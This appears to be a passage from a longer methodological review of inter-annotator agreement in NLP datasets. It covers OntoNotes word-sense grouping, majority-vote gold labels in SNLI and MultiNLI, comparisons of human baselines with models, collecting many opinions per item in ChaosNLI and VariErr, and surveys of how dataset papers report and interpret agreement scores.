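The 90% threshold ignores chance agreement, so a word with one dominant sense could pass even if the annotators never agreed on a single example of the rare one. A word with four equally common senses would fail at 89%, although its kappa would be 0.85. Duffield and colleagues observed that verbs remaining below 85% tended to be frequent ones with high entropy, meaning their uses are spread widely over several senses. These verbs are probably harder to label anyway, but the threshold is also stricter for them.

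Agreement on OntoNotes senses can be well above chance. Brown and colleagues examined 40 verbs with about six OntoNotes senses each, choosing sentences so that each verb's most frequent sense made up roughly half of its sample. Raw agreement was 91%. If the other sentences were spread evenly over five senses, chance agreement would be 30% and kappa about 0.87. In ordinary text, the most frequent sense would often make up a larger share, so kappa would tend to be lower at the same raw agreement.

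A sample of 50 sentences is also small for a pass mark of 90%. Two annotators who would agree on 85% of all sentences containing a word would still agree on at least 45 of a random 50 about 22% of the time. If they took the test twice, they would pass at least once about 39% of the time, even if the revision in between had no effect. Luck cannot explain the improvement for "split", but it could explain why some words narrowly passed on a second attempt.

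### Why coarser senses raise agreement

Annotators might disagree about WordNet senses because the lists are too long to keep in mind. If so, a project could show them fewer senses at a time without merging any. Brown and colleagues tested this with the same 40 verbs.

| Senses available to annotators | Average number | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All of the verb's WordNet senses | 14.6 | 56% |
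| Only the WordNet senses within one OntoNotes group | 5.6 | 53% |
| OntoNotes senses | 6.2 | 91% |

Shortening the WordNet list did not raise agreement. Annotators using the short list agreed 53% of the time, while others who labelled the same sentences with the full list agreed 59% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. After adjusting for the number of senses, Brown and colleagues estimated that coarse senses raised agreement by 19 percentage points over the short WordNet list.

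Coarseness may not explain all 19 points. Unlike the WordNet senses, the OntoNotes senses had already been tested and revised. The shorter WordNet lists also contained only closely related senses, so annotators lost the easy choices along with the surplus ones. Still, the result is good evidence that hiding irrelevant senses won't solve the problem.

### Effects on automatic systems

Programs also scored higher with coarse senses. Hovy and colleagues reported 86.3% accuracy on verbs for a system trained on the new OntoNotes data, about 10% better than an earlier result with WordNet senses. *Criteria for Manual Clustering of Verb Senses* (Duffield, Hwang and colleagues, 2007) reports 86.7% for the new senses and just over 70% for fine ones.

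Part of any gain in accuracy from coarser senses comes from more lenient scoring. The system that Palmer and colleagues built chose the correct WordNet sense for 62.5% of the Senseval-2 verbs. The same answers scored 71.7% when any sense from the correct group counted as right. Training the system on the groups made no significant difference to its overall score on them, so in that experiment coarser senses did not help it learn.

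Merging also makes guessing more successful. If a verb's four senses account for 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% of its uses, a program that always picks the same sense is right at most 30% of the time. Merging the two most common senses raises that maximum to 60%. Erk and colleagues pointed out that even with coarse senses, the best systems of the time for labelling every word in a text were only a few percentage points better than always choosing the most frequent sense.

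### The case for and against the method

Brown and colleagues defended coarse senses on practical grounds. Software is unlikely to become more accurate than the labels it learns from, and they thought disambiguation needed to be more than 90% accurate to help with larger tasks such as searching for information. Coarse senses improved the accuracy of both the labels and the software. Hovy and colleagues also found that annotators worked at least three times as fast with coarse senses.

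Dictionaries divide the same word in different ways, so merging WordNet senses does not necessarily erase an established fact about English. Hector, the dictionary that Senseval-1 used, has 27 senses of "shake", and WordNet has 15. Hector separates shaking hands from shaking a fist, while WordNet separates gentle tremors from rapid vibrations. Palmer and colleagues considered both divisions reasonable. They claimed only that their own sense groups were useful, and accepted that other groups might suit other purposes better.

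The objection is that the resulting senses record what annotators can separate quickly, which may differ from what a word means. WordNet has eight senses of "control" and OntoNotes has two, one for exercising power or keeping something within limits and one for checking against a standard. "Control" would therefore get the same label in "the army controls the city" and "the drug controls the fever". Someone who later used OntoNotes to study "control" would find no evidence of this difference, because the linguists had removed it before the main annotation began.

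Robert Krovetz argued in a paper in the ACL-SIGLEX collection that people reliably separate unrelated meanings of a word, such as "race" in "horse race" and "human race", but disagree about related ones. He proposed using inconsistent labels as a sign that two senses are related. OntoNotes used inconsistent labels to decide which senses to rewrite, and its final list of senses does not show which ones people had confused.

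Palmer and colleagues ran a small test of whether the lost distinctions matter. They asked native speakers of four languages to translate "develop" in sentences illustrating its different senses. The Portuguese translations required even fewer distinctions than the groups provided. German had two main translations, but some of the groups combined senses that are translated differently. Korean and Chinese had almost as many translations as WordNet had senses. The coarse senses would therefore be enough for translating into Portuguese, but a program translating into Korean would have to recover distinctions that the annotators had never recorded.

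### Rating several senses at once

OntoNotes changed the list of senses but still asked annotators to choose one sense per use. Erk and colleagues questioned that requirement. They gave three annotators 430 sentences, each containing one of 11 words, and asked them to rate how well every WordNet sense of that word fitted, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical). They deliberately did not train the annotators to draw the same boundaries between senses.

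In one sentence, a question had "provoked arguments in America" about a literary anthology. One annotator gave the sense "controversy" a 5 and the senses "statement", "debate" and "line of reasoning" a 4 each. A project that accepts a single label would have recorded only "controversy". If another annotator had chosen "debate", the project would have counted a disagreement, even if both annotators thought both senses applied.

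Such overlap was common. On average, annotators rated at least two senses 3 or higher in 79% of the sentences and gave at least two the top rating in 28%. Erk and colleagues could compare the ratings for 200 of the sentences with labels from SemCor, an earlier collection that gave none of these sentences more than one sense.

They also examined whether coarser senses would remove the overlap. They treated two senses as candidates for merging if an annotator's ratings for them rose and fell together across sentences. Even so, between 43% and 72% of sentences, depending on the annotator, had at least two senses rated 3 or higher that did not qualify for merging. These figures may be too high, because with 50 sentences or fewer per word, the analysis could have missed some senses that belonged together. A rating of 3 also meant only "similar". When only senses rated 5 were counted, the range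 was 5% to 8%. Coarser senses might therefore resolve most cases where two senses fit perfectly, but many partial overlaps would remain.

The annotators' ratings correlated only moderately with each other, at 0.47 to 0.54, so graded ratings do not make people agree. But they show which senses an annotator considered close, information that is lost when annotators must choose one sense. In *Measuring Word Meaning in Context*, Erk, McCarthy and Gaylord later warned that thorough training on fixed senses could lead annotators to treat each sense as either right or wrong. High agreement after such training is therefore weak evidence that the meanings have sharp boundaries.

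### Differences between words and between annotators

Low agreement on a word can come from its senses, from the sentences in the sample or from the people labelling it. Rebecca Passonneau and her colleagues tried to separate these causes by having the same trained students label ten common words. *Making Sense of Word Sense Variation* (Passonneau, Salleb-Aouissi and Ide, 2009) reports a pilot in which six annotators agreed more when the context was specific. All six chose the same sense of "long" in "18 long months", but they split three to three over whether "fair" in "a fair punishment" meant unbiased or not excessive. Merging three pairs of similar senses of "land" raised alpha only from 0.26 to 0.37, so similar senses explained only part of the disagreement.

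A larger round used 100 new sentences for each word. In *Word Sense Annotation of Polysemous Words by Multiple Annotators*, Passonneau, Salleb-Aoussi and colleagues report alpha values from 0.37 for "know" and "say" to 0.68 for "time". The number of senses did not explain the differences. "Time" has ten senses in WordNet, while "quiet", with six, had an alpha of only 0.49.

Some of the disagreement came from individual annotators' habits. Alpha for "long" was 0.67 with all six annotators and 0.80 with one of them excluded. That annotator had joined late and had probably been trained differently, and treated phrases such as "in the long term" as fixed expressions with their own meanings, while the others gave "long" one of its usual senses. For "quiet", one annotator tended to choose the first sense where another chose the third, and vice versa. A linguist who saw only the low overall figure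 might have merged senses that most annotators could tell apart.

The OntoNotes project could not easily notice such habits, because only two people labelled each test sample. When a revised verb went back for testing, Duffield and colleagues gave it to different annotators so that nobody could rely on memories of the first round, but this changed the definitions and the people together. If agreement then rose from 80% to 90%, the new senses might have been clearer, or the new annotators might have had more similar habits. The project could have separated these explanations by having the second pair also label some sentences with the old senses.

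## Sentence inference benchmarks and the majority vote

In natural language inference, a person or program reads one sentence, the premise, and decides whether a second sentence, the hypothesis, must be true given the premise (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). For example, "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors", contradicts "The dogs are sitting on a couch" and is neutral towards "The dogs are chasing a stick".

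Researchers have used sentence inference to test whether programs understand language, but they defined it loosely. By the usual definition, a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) recount an early dispute over this looseness. Zaenen and colleagues wanted precise rules about how much outside knowledge a reader may use, while Manning wanted untrained people to infer whatever came naturally. Most later datasets followed Manning's approach. The OntoNotes linguists had rewritten word senses until two annotators agreed, but the makers of inference datasets gave annotators few instructions, collected several judgments on each pair of sentences and recorded the most common one.

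### Cheap labels from a crowd

Collecting several opinions became affordable when researchers began hiring people online. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments. They collected ten labels per item on five language tasks that already had expert labels. When workers rated the emotions in news headlines, the average of four workers' ratings matched the experts about as well as a single expert's ratings did. The exception was the emotion of fear, for which even ten workers were not enough.

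One of the five tasks was an early version of sentence inference with two labels. The majority vote of ten workers matched the expert label on 89.7% of sentence pairs, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% and 96% of pairs in different parts of the same dataset. The 8,000 labels cost $8. In another task, workers chose among three senses of "president" in 177 passages, and their majority vote differed from the expert label only once. In that case the expert label was wrong. It classed the president of Egypt as the head of a company, and workers voted nine to one against it.

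Voting works well when each item has a right answer and people make independent mistakes. If five annotators are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right 94% of the time. But some sentences are ambiguous. If 60% of people read a sentence one way and 40% the other, a majority of five random annotators will choose the less common reading about 32% of the time. Someone who sees only the winning label can't tell whether the item had one right answer or was ambiguous.

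### How SNLI chose its gold labels

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues applied voting on a large scale in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). Their Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,152 sentence pairs. About 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers read photo captions without seeing the photos and wrote three new captions for each. One had to be definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false.

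In earlier datasets, it could be unclear whether two sentences described the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" if both describe the same boat, but the pair is neutral if they describe different boats. Using captions helped because workers wrote both contradictory and neutral captions for a single scene, so they could usually assume that the two sentences were about the same things.

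The researchers then had about 10% of the pairs checked, including all those used for testing. Four more annotators labelled each of these pairs, giving it five labels including the author's own. After finding that some early workers had guessed at random, the researchers deleted that work and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. If at least three of the five labels matched, the shared label became the gold label. Pairs with no majority stayed in the published files, but the researchers left them out of training and testing.

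Bowman and colleagues report that 58.3% of the checked pairs were unanimous, 2.0% had no gold label, and individual labels matched the gold label 89.0% of the time. These figures are enough to estimate roughly how annotators split on the remaining pairs.

| Vote among five annotators | Share of checked pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five to none | 58% | Gold label |
| Four to one | About 25% | Gold label |
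| Three votes for one label | About 15% | Gold label |
| No label with three votes | 2% | Left out |

Any two annotators therefore agreed on roughly 80% of sentence pairs. The three labels were about equally common, so chance agreement is 33%, which gives a kappa of 0.70, the same as the Fleiss's kappa that Bowman and colleagues report. By category, kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

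Under the 1969 television policy, the overall agreement of 0.70 would have supported only tentative conclusions, and the neutral category would have failed. Bowman and colleagues applied no cut-off to the dataset or its categories. They called the overall agreement "extremely high" and suggested that some of the disagreement came from the uncertainty of everyday inference. Their quality check applied to individual pairs and was lenient, since 63% of pairs would still have received a gold label if all five annotators had picked labels at random.

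Later writers often cited the most flattering figure. *Probing the Natural Language Inference Task with Automated Reasoning Tools* (2020) gives the 98% of pairs with at least three matching votes as evidence of "high inter-annotator agreement". That is well above the 63% expected from random labels, but it includes pairs that split three to two. One of the five votes came from the person who wrote the hypothesis with a particular label in mind. When that person was in the majority of a three-to-two vote, the other four annotators had split evenly.

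### Agreement becomes human performance

Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, copied SNLI's design for a corpus called MultiNLI. Its 433,000 pairs draw on ten kinds of English, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The results were almost the same, with 58.2% of checked pairs unanimous, 88.7% of individual labels matching the gold label and 1.8% of pairs lacking a gold label. To encourage careful work, the researchers labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid annotators a $1 bonus for each label that matched theirs. On ambiguous pairs, this also rewards annotators for guessing how the researchers read the sentences.

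Williams and colleagues listed the 89.0% agreement on SNLI in the same table as the 86.7% accuracy of a leading program, and wrote that the best programs were within a few percentage points of "human accuracy". Stolcke and colleagues had made the same comparison in 2000 for telephone conversations. In SNLI, though, each person's own vote helps decide the gold label they are scored against. If five people labelled at random, each would match the group's gold label about 65% of the time, on the pairs that had one.

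Individual agreement is also an odd upper limit for a program's score, because a program can exceed it by predicting how a group will vote. When five annotators split three to two, they match the gold label 60% of the time on average, but a program that predicts the majority answer matches it every time.

A better baseline comes from hiring a new group of people and scoring their majority vote. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) did this for GLUE, a set of nine language tests that included MultiNLI. Workers studied 20 examples of a task, and then five workers labelled each test item, for up to 500 items per task. The table compares the scores of their majority votes with those of BERT, a leading language model of the time. "Familiar" sources are those that also appear in MultiNLI's training data.

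| Test | People, all items | BERT, all items | People, unanimous items | BERT, unanimous items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, familiar sources | 92.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| MultiNLI, new sources | 92.8% | 85.9% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Duplicate questions on Quora | 80.4% | 89.3% | 89.4% | 92.5% |

On MultiNLI, people almost never differed from the gold label when all five annotators had agreed on it, so most of their supposed errors were on items the annotators had disagreed on. On the Quora questions, BERT scored higher than people even on the unanimous items. Nangia and Bowman could not work out concise instructions that matched the supplied labels, so their workers had to guess the original annotators' conventions from 20 examples. BERT had learned those conventions from 364,000 examples, so its higher score is weak evidence that it understood the questions better.

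How far a model falls short of human performance can depend on how researchers measure human performance. *KLUE* (2021), a Korean benchmark, reports that individual annotators matched its gold inference labels 91% of the time and the majority vote matched them 98%. Its best model scored 89.77%, about one point below the first figure and eight below the second. *KLUE* uses the second figure and concludes that models still have room to improve.

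By 2023, the human baseline had fallen to 23rd in GLUE's public ranking and eighth in that of its successor, *SuperGLUE* (2019). In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue that these comparisons were unfair. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people had labelled only 100 items, while the models took the full test. With 100 items, a human score of 90% has a margin of error of about six points, which is larger than many of the models' leads. Declerck and colleagues also found wrong and ambiguous gold labels. A model can match such a label by learning accidental patterns in the training data, but a person who reads the item correctly is marked wrong.

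### Fifty opinions on each pair

If disagreement about inferences were only noise, the opinions on each pair would cluster around one answer, and collecting more opinions would make that answer clearer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with 500 pairs from five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI. They had 50 people rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing workers whose ratings seldom matched anyone else's and pairs with too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

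For each pair, they fitted two statistical models to some of the ratings, then checked which better predicted ten ratings they had held back. One model assumed a single bell curve around a true answer, and the other could use several curves. Most pairs needed only one curve, but 20% had a second cluster with more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra curves generally predicted the held-back ratings better. For example, people disagreed about whether swatting something necessarily means hitting it forcefully. Averaging more ratings would produce a value between the two groups that few people in either would choose.

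Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether people disagreed because isolated sentences leave out too much context. They showed raters the same comparison as two words, as two sentences, or as a sentence following a full paragraph. The variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which could explain some of the increase, but there was no sign that context made raters agree more.

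### A hundred opinions on the close votes

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) presented ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs whose gold label had won only three of the five original votes. They expected good annotators to disagree, so they could not use agreement to screen them. Instead they mixed in easy pairs on which more than 95% of an earlier group had agreed, and blocked anyone who got too many of those wrong.

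The most popular label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The changed pairs made up about 4% and 5% of the full sets from which the pairs came. In one SNLI pair, a woman is sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is that she is listening to music. The five original annotators voted three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. For other pairs, the additional votes did not settle the label. The new annotators split 50 to 50, for example, over whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

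Nie and colleagues collected another 100 labels from different people for each of 200 pairs from each source. The table compares the majority vote of these labels with RoBERTa, the most accurate model on these pairs.

| Close pairs from | Scored against | RoBERTa | New group of 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Original gold label | 74.9% | 77.5% |
| SNLI | Majority of 100 | 78.7% | 94% |
| MultiNLI | Original gold label | 67.4% | 66% |
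| MultiNLI | Majority of 100 | 63.5% | 86% |

RoBERTa looks about as good as people when scored against the original labels, but it is 15 to 23 points worse than people when scored against the larger vote. The original labels came from five-person votes, which were too noisy on these pairs to show the difference.

Nie and colleagues sorted the pairs by how widely each pair's 100 labels were spread, and found that models' accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least. Most of the models' remaining errors on these benchmarks were therefore on pairs that also divided people. Nie and colleagues questioned whether it was useful to keep improving accuracy on those pairs, because predicting the majority label for them is little better than guessing.

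They proposed scoring models on how well they predict the full distribution of people's labels. The models of 2020 did this badly. On a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 is the greatest possible difference, the labels from two separate groups of 100 people differed by about 0.07 on the MultiNLI pairs. The best model's predictions differed from people's labels by 0.31, slightly worse than giving every label the same probability.

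### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, had already argued that most questions about meaning have no single correct label. They had asked crowd workers how a drug and a disease were related in medical sentences. The workers all agreed that "Antibiotics are the first line treatment for indications of typhus" says that antibiotics treat typhus. They disagreed about a sentence saying that, when antibiotics were in short supply, DDT was used against the insects that carry typhus. A reader could infer from this sentence that antibiotics treat typhus, but it doesn't clearly say so. The disagreement shows that the second sentence is a less clear example of how writers express treatment, so a program learning from both sentences should give it less weight.

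In their view, detailed guidelines remove this information by making annotators choose labels they may not believe, which raises agreement without improving the data. They cite guidelines under which the sentence "Monica Lewinsky came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" states that Lewinsky is located in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on a reading that most people would reject.

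Their solution was to have about 15 people label each sentence and to keep the count for every label. The counts can show that a sentence is vague, that two categories overlap or that a worker is careless. A follow-up paper, *Empirical methodology for crowdsourcing ground truth*, compared this method with majority voting on four tasks and concluded that measuring disagreement was essential for good data.

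Aroyo and Welty went further and claimed that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative". Their examples don't support that, and some labels are wrong, like the one that made Egypt's president the head of a company. Their own method doesn't support it either, since it treats some workers as low quality. They excluded people who consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. The second condition protects a minority whose members agree with each other, which matters when opinions differ between social groups, but the method could still exclude a careful person with an unusual reading.

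### Separating errors from real differences

Vote counts do not show why someone chose an unpopular label. To find out, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, asked four annotators to give each of 500 MultiNLI pairs from ChaosNLI one or more labels and to explain each label in a sentence. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

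The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. By this test, 129 of the 878 labels (15%) were errors. One annotator had claimed that the Jesuits' presence in Asia helped to convert local people, although the premise said that they had made little effort to do so. All four annotators later rejected this explanation. With the errors removed, the pairs still had an average of 1.5 acceptable labels each, so errors explained only part of the disagreement.

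Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only the labels and explanations that the annotators who gave them still accepted, and to 0.69 when they instead kept those that most of the other annotators accepted. The increase to 0.69 is partly a result of the method itself, because labels that other annotators reject are likely to be ones they did not choose themselves.

What counts as an error is also debatable. In one example, the premise was that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the hypothesis was that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator chose contradiction, then withdrew it, although two of the other three found the explanation for it acceptable. The annotator may have spotted a mistake or deferred to a colleague who argued that the premise gives no maximum price.

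Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested ways of finding the errors automatically. When they ranked the 878 labels by how few of ChaosNLI's 100 workers had chosen them, only 35 of the 100 least popular labels were errors. That is more than twice the overall error rate, so unpopularity is some evidence of a mistake. But discarding those 100 labels would also have removed 65 that at least one annotator who had assigned them still defended after a second look. Ranking labels by how many explanations the other annotators accepted found 47 errors in the top 100, and GPT-4, which also read the explanations, found 46.

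*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same data to show how a statistical model can separate an item's difficulty from stable differences between annotators. This is possible because the annotators judged the same items more than once. Five labels collected once, as in SNLI, do not show whether an annotator would choose the same label again.

### Predicting the spread of labels

Many researchers still use only the majority label. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which tests large language models on SNLI and MultiNLI, follows the original practice of leaving out MultiNLI pairs without a gold label. Since 2021, however, a series of competitions called Learning with Disagreements has scored programs on the labels that voting would discard.

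Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third LeWiDi competition, which covered inference, irony, sarcasm and paraphrase. In one task, programs predicted the share of annotators who would choose each label. In the other, they predicted which label a particular annotator would choose. The three best systems overall predicted individual annotators' labels first, then added them up to get the shares. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes the winner, a language model that saw examples of a person's earlier labels before predicting the next one. Those examples improved its predictions a great deal, while information such as age and gender made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped.

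How well systems predicted individual annotators' labels depended heavily on the dataset. On the VariErr inference pairs, all labelled by the same four people, the best system's average error was 12%, against 35% for always guessing the most common label. On the irony data, labelled by 506 people, the figures were 29% and 32%. The best inference systems used the annotators' written explanations, which often reveal the label. If a system could read the explanations for the pair it was predicting, its score would be weak evidence of how well it would do without them.

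Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not show whether programs can predict the views of new annotators. It also used only the first round of VariErr labels, so a program could get credit for predicting a label that the annotator later withdrew as a mistake.

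## What surveys of dataset papers find

Leading conferences and journals in language research regularly publish datasets with agreement below 0.67, the minimum for even tentative conclusions under the 1969 television policy. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) collected the agreement scores from papers that introduced text datasets. Most of the alpha values were below 0.67, and few were above 0.80.

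Klie and colleagues found the papers through Papers With Code, a volunteer-run list of machine-learning datasets, and kept the 591 published at the field's main venues. In 298 of these, people had labelled or written the data. The list is skewed towards popular and recent datasets, so Klie and colleagues think their results probably make the field look better than it is. One researcher coded all the papers, which took more than 100 hours, so the survey could not report agreement between coders.

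Of the 298 papers, 156 (52%) reported agreement. Most used Cohen's or Fleiss's kappa, alpha or raw agreement. About 11% of the papers that reported agreement gave only the raw figure, and ten papers did not clearly name their measure. In 52% of cases, authors gave the score without comment. In 27% they described it in their own words, sometimes calling values below 0.3 reasonable. They cited a published scale to interpret it in only 16% of cases, and compared it with earlier studies in 5%.

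Klie and colleagues also describe several misuses, most of them without counts. Some papers reported Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators, when more than two people had labelled each item. Seven papers used correlation, which can be perfect even if one annotator always gives higher scores than the other. Landis and Koch introduced their scale with an example in which neurologists sorted patients into four categories. Klie and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say the scale assumes two categories and criticize its use with more.

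Small samples are a more serious problem. Authors calculated 91 of the scores on only part of the dataset, and 47 of those on 200 items or fewer. Klie and colleagues estimate that measuring an agreement of 0.8 to within 0.05 takes about 500 items. They found no confidence intervals for agreement scores.

### What authors do about low agreement

The survey counts the steps authors took to improve their data but doesn't record which scores prompted them. Authors corrected labels in 68 papers, removed annotators in 39, revised the categories or guidelines in 31 and discarded items because of disagreement in 29. Klie and colleagues recommend finding out why annotators disagree before discarding anything, and prefer better guidelines to filtering.

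Two papers from 2026 treat low agreement scores differently. *Metag* (2026) describes a dataset that links requests for changes to a research paper with the edits that followed. Two annotators chose exactly the same edits for only 37% of requests, and kappa was 0.369 on whether a request had led to any edit. *Metag* called this "fair agreement" and kept only the edits that both annotators had marked. That probably removes many mistakes, but it also removes correct links that one annotator missed.

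*CUA-SWE* (2026) studies AI agents that fix software by operating its visual interface. Reviewers agreed well on whether an agent had looked at the relevant screen, but less well on which stage of the work it had reached. *CUA-SWE* keeps the stage labels, calls them exploratory and prints the original agreement figures, so readers can decide how much weight to give the labels. The television researchers did something similar with their middling variables.

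### What authors disclose

Reporting was worse in a sample from outside specialist language research. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (Geiger, Yu and colleagues, 2019) examined 164 papers about classifying tweets, in fields such as public health and cybersecurity. In 74 of them, people had produced new labels. Of these, 18 did not say who the labellers were, and 34 did not say whether more than one person had labelled any item. Another 37 said that more than one person had labelled at least some items, and 26 of those, little more than a third of the 74, reported agreement.

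Geiger and colleagues' figures show why the number of labellers matters. In their first round, all five labellers gave the same answer 67% of the time. In a second round, at least two people rechecked each paper, and agreement rose to 85%. If each labeller independently gave the standard answer 92% of the time, five would all agree about 66% of the time, and two would agree about 85% of the time. Using fewer people could explain the whole increase. The people rechecking had also seen a summary of the first round's answers.

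A much larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025. For 90% of tasks, authors reported how they had recruited annotators, but they released their guidelines for only 34% and described any training for 19%. They also often left out agreement scores, especially when people were judging a model's output rather than building a dataset.

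As part of the audit, Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether a conference checklist had improved reporting. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist in 2022 to ask authors about data, annotation and ethics. The researchers calculated the share of relevant details that authors reported for each task. The average share rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, made a small jump in 2022 and then grew more slowly. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate effect. One possible reason is that the checklist formalised habits that were already spreading, partly through an earlier checklist from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

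The checklists that Klie and colleagues reviewed deal mainly with bias, annotators' backgrounds and intended use. They found none designed for managing data quality overall, and urged conference organisers to adopt one. The closest they mention is a 2011 checklist for reporting agreement studies, written for clinical trials. Neither survey describes a checklist that sets a minimum score.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues report an average alpha of 0.585 among their human annotators, which they describe as "commonly regarded as decent agreement". Under the television policy, that would have been too low for the data to be used. Agreement varied by category, however. Alpha was above 0.8 for explicit facts such as annotators' pay or the name of the agreement measure, and lower for recruitment and the availability of guidelines. The 90% and 34% figures above are therefore among the audit's less certain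 results.

### How authors choose a scale

When authors do cite a scale, they can choose among several that give different verdicts on the same number.

| Data | Score | Authors' verdict | Verdict on another scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| French Facebook comments | 0.80 | Strong (Krippendorff) and substantial (Landis and Koch) | Excellent, on the scale used for the Setswana tweets |
| Student reflections, hardest category | 0.68 | Enough for tentative conclusions (Krippendorff) | Substantial (Landis and Koch) |
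| Setswana tweets | 0.76 | Excellent (bands divided at 0.40 and 0.75) | Enough only for tentative conclusions (Krippendorff) |

The French comments come from *SPOT* (Berriche, Nouri and colleagues, 2025). One researcher labelled each of 43,305 comments by whether it challenged or interrupted the discussion, and two others independently labelled 500 of them. Alpha was 0.804. Unusually, *SPOT* also reports a 95% confidence interval, 0.75 to 0.86, so the true value could easily be above or below 0.80.

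A high alpha also seems to have been easier to reach on the sample of 500 than on the whole corpus. Raw agreement was 0.907, which gives the published alpha of 0.804 only if about 39% of the labels in the sample marked a challenge. That is about four times the share in the full corpus, 9.9%. If annotators agreed just as often on a sample with the corpus's share of challenges, alpha would be about 0.48. That estimate may be too low, since ordinary comments could be easier to label than challenges.

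In *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (Minish, Galster and Gilson, 2026), three annotators looked for eight features in students' written reflections. The project could proceed only once alpha exceeded 0.67 for each feature. For "Perspective" (considering someone else's point of view), alpha was 0.33 on the first 100 texts. The annotators discussed their disagreements, rewrote the guidelines and reached 0.68 on another 100.

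That barely passes. "Perspective" appeared in a fifth of responses in the final dataset. If it was equally common in those 100 texts, a two-to-one split between annotators on one more text would have lowered alpha to about 0.66. A later check gave 0.76, so the new guidelines probably helped, although the annotators had also had more practice by then.

The Setswana tweets come from *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026). Three native speakers labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. The score of 0.76 is Randolph's kappa, which models chance in the same way as S, the 1954 coefficient, so including labels that nobody uses raises it. Almost nobody used "mixed" or "indeterminate". If chance agreement is calculated from the actual proportions of the final labels, kappa is about 0.70,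 below the paper's threshold for "excellent".

Agreement also fell from 0.92 in the first batch of tweets to 0.60 in the last, which the overall score does not show. Abdulmumin and colleagues used timestamps to look for the cause and found that kappa was 0.98 when all three annotators labelled a tweet within the same minute, but 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. They suggest that academic deadlines spread out the later work and lowered its quality. Another possibility is that annotators who labelled a tweet in the same minute were sitting together and talking. The software hid their labels from each other, but timestamps can't show whether they conferred, and if they did, the early scores are less trustworthy than the later ones.

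In *Counting on Consensus*, James notes that no set of thresholds is universally accepted and argues that researchers should interpret a score in light of the task and the data. James also recommends reporting confidence intervals and examining patterns of disagreement. These three papers support that advice, because readers learn more about each dataset from an interval, a count of split texts or a breakdown by batch than from the adjective used to describe its agreement.

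### What a single score leaves out

The handbook chapter *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) argues that researchers should use agreement to explore their data as well as to accept or reject a labelling scheme. In one project, four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.786 overall and 0.794 for replies in which the character tried to answer the question, but only 0.097 for the half of the replies in which it changed the subject. The annotators could tell that evasive replies were generally less coherent than direct answers, but could not reliably rank one evasive reply above another.

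Artstein compares this to guessing the weights of elephants and mice. Two people whose guesses are useless within each species will still agree closely overall, because both know that elephants are heavier. The overall agreement would mislead a researcher who wants to compare elephants with each other.

The score also depends on who does the labelling. In another of Artstein's examples, five people judged computer-generated sentences, and alpha for the whole group was 0.708. Among the ten possible pairs, it ranged from 0.593 to 0.801. Three pairs fell below the lower cut-off of 0.67, six fell between that and the upper cut-off of 0.80, and one was above 0.80. A project that hired only two of these people could therefore have got any of the three results, depending on which two it chose.

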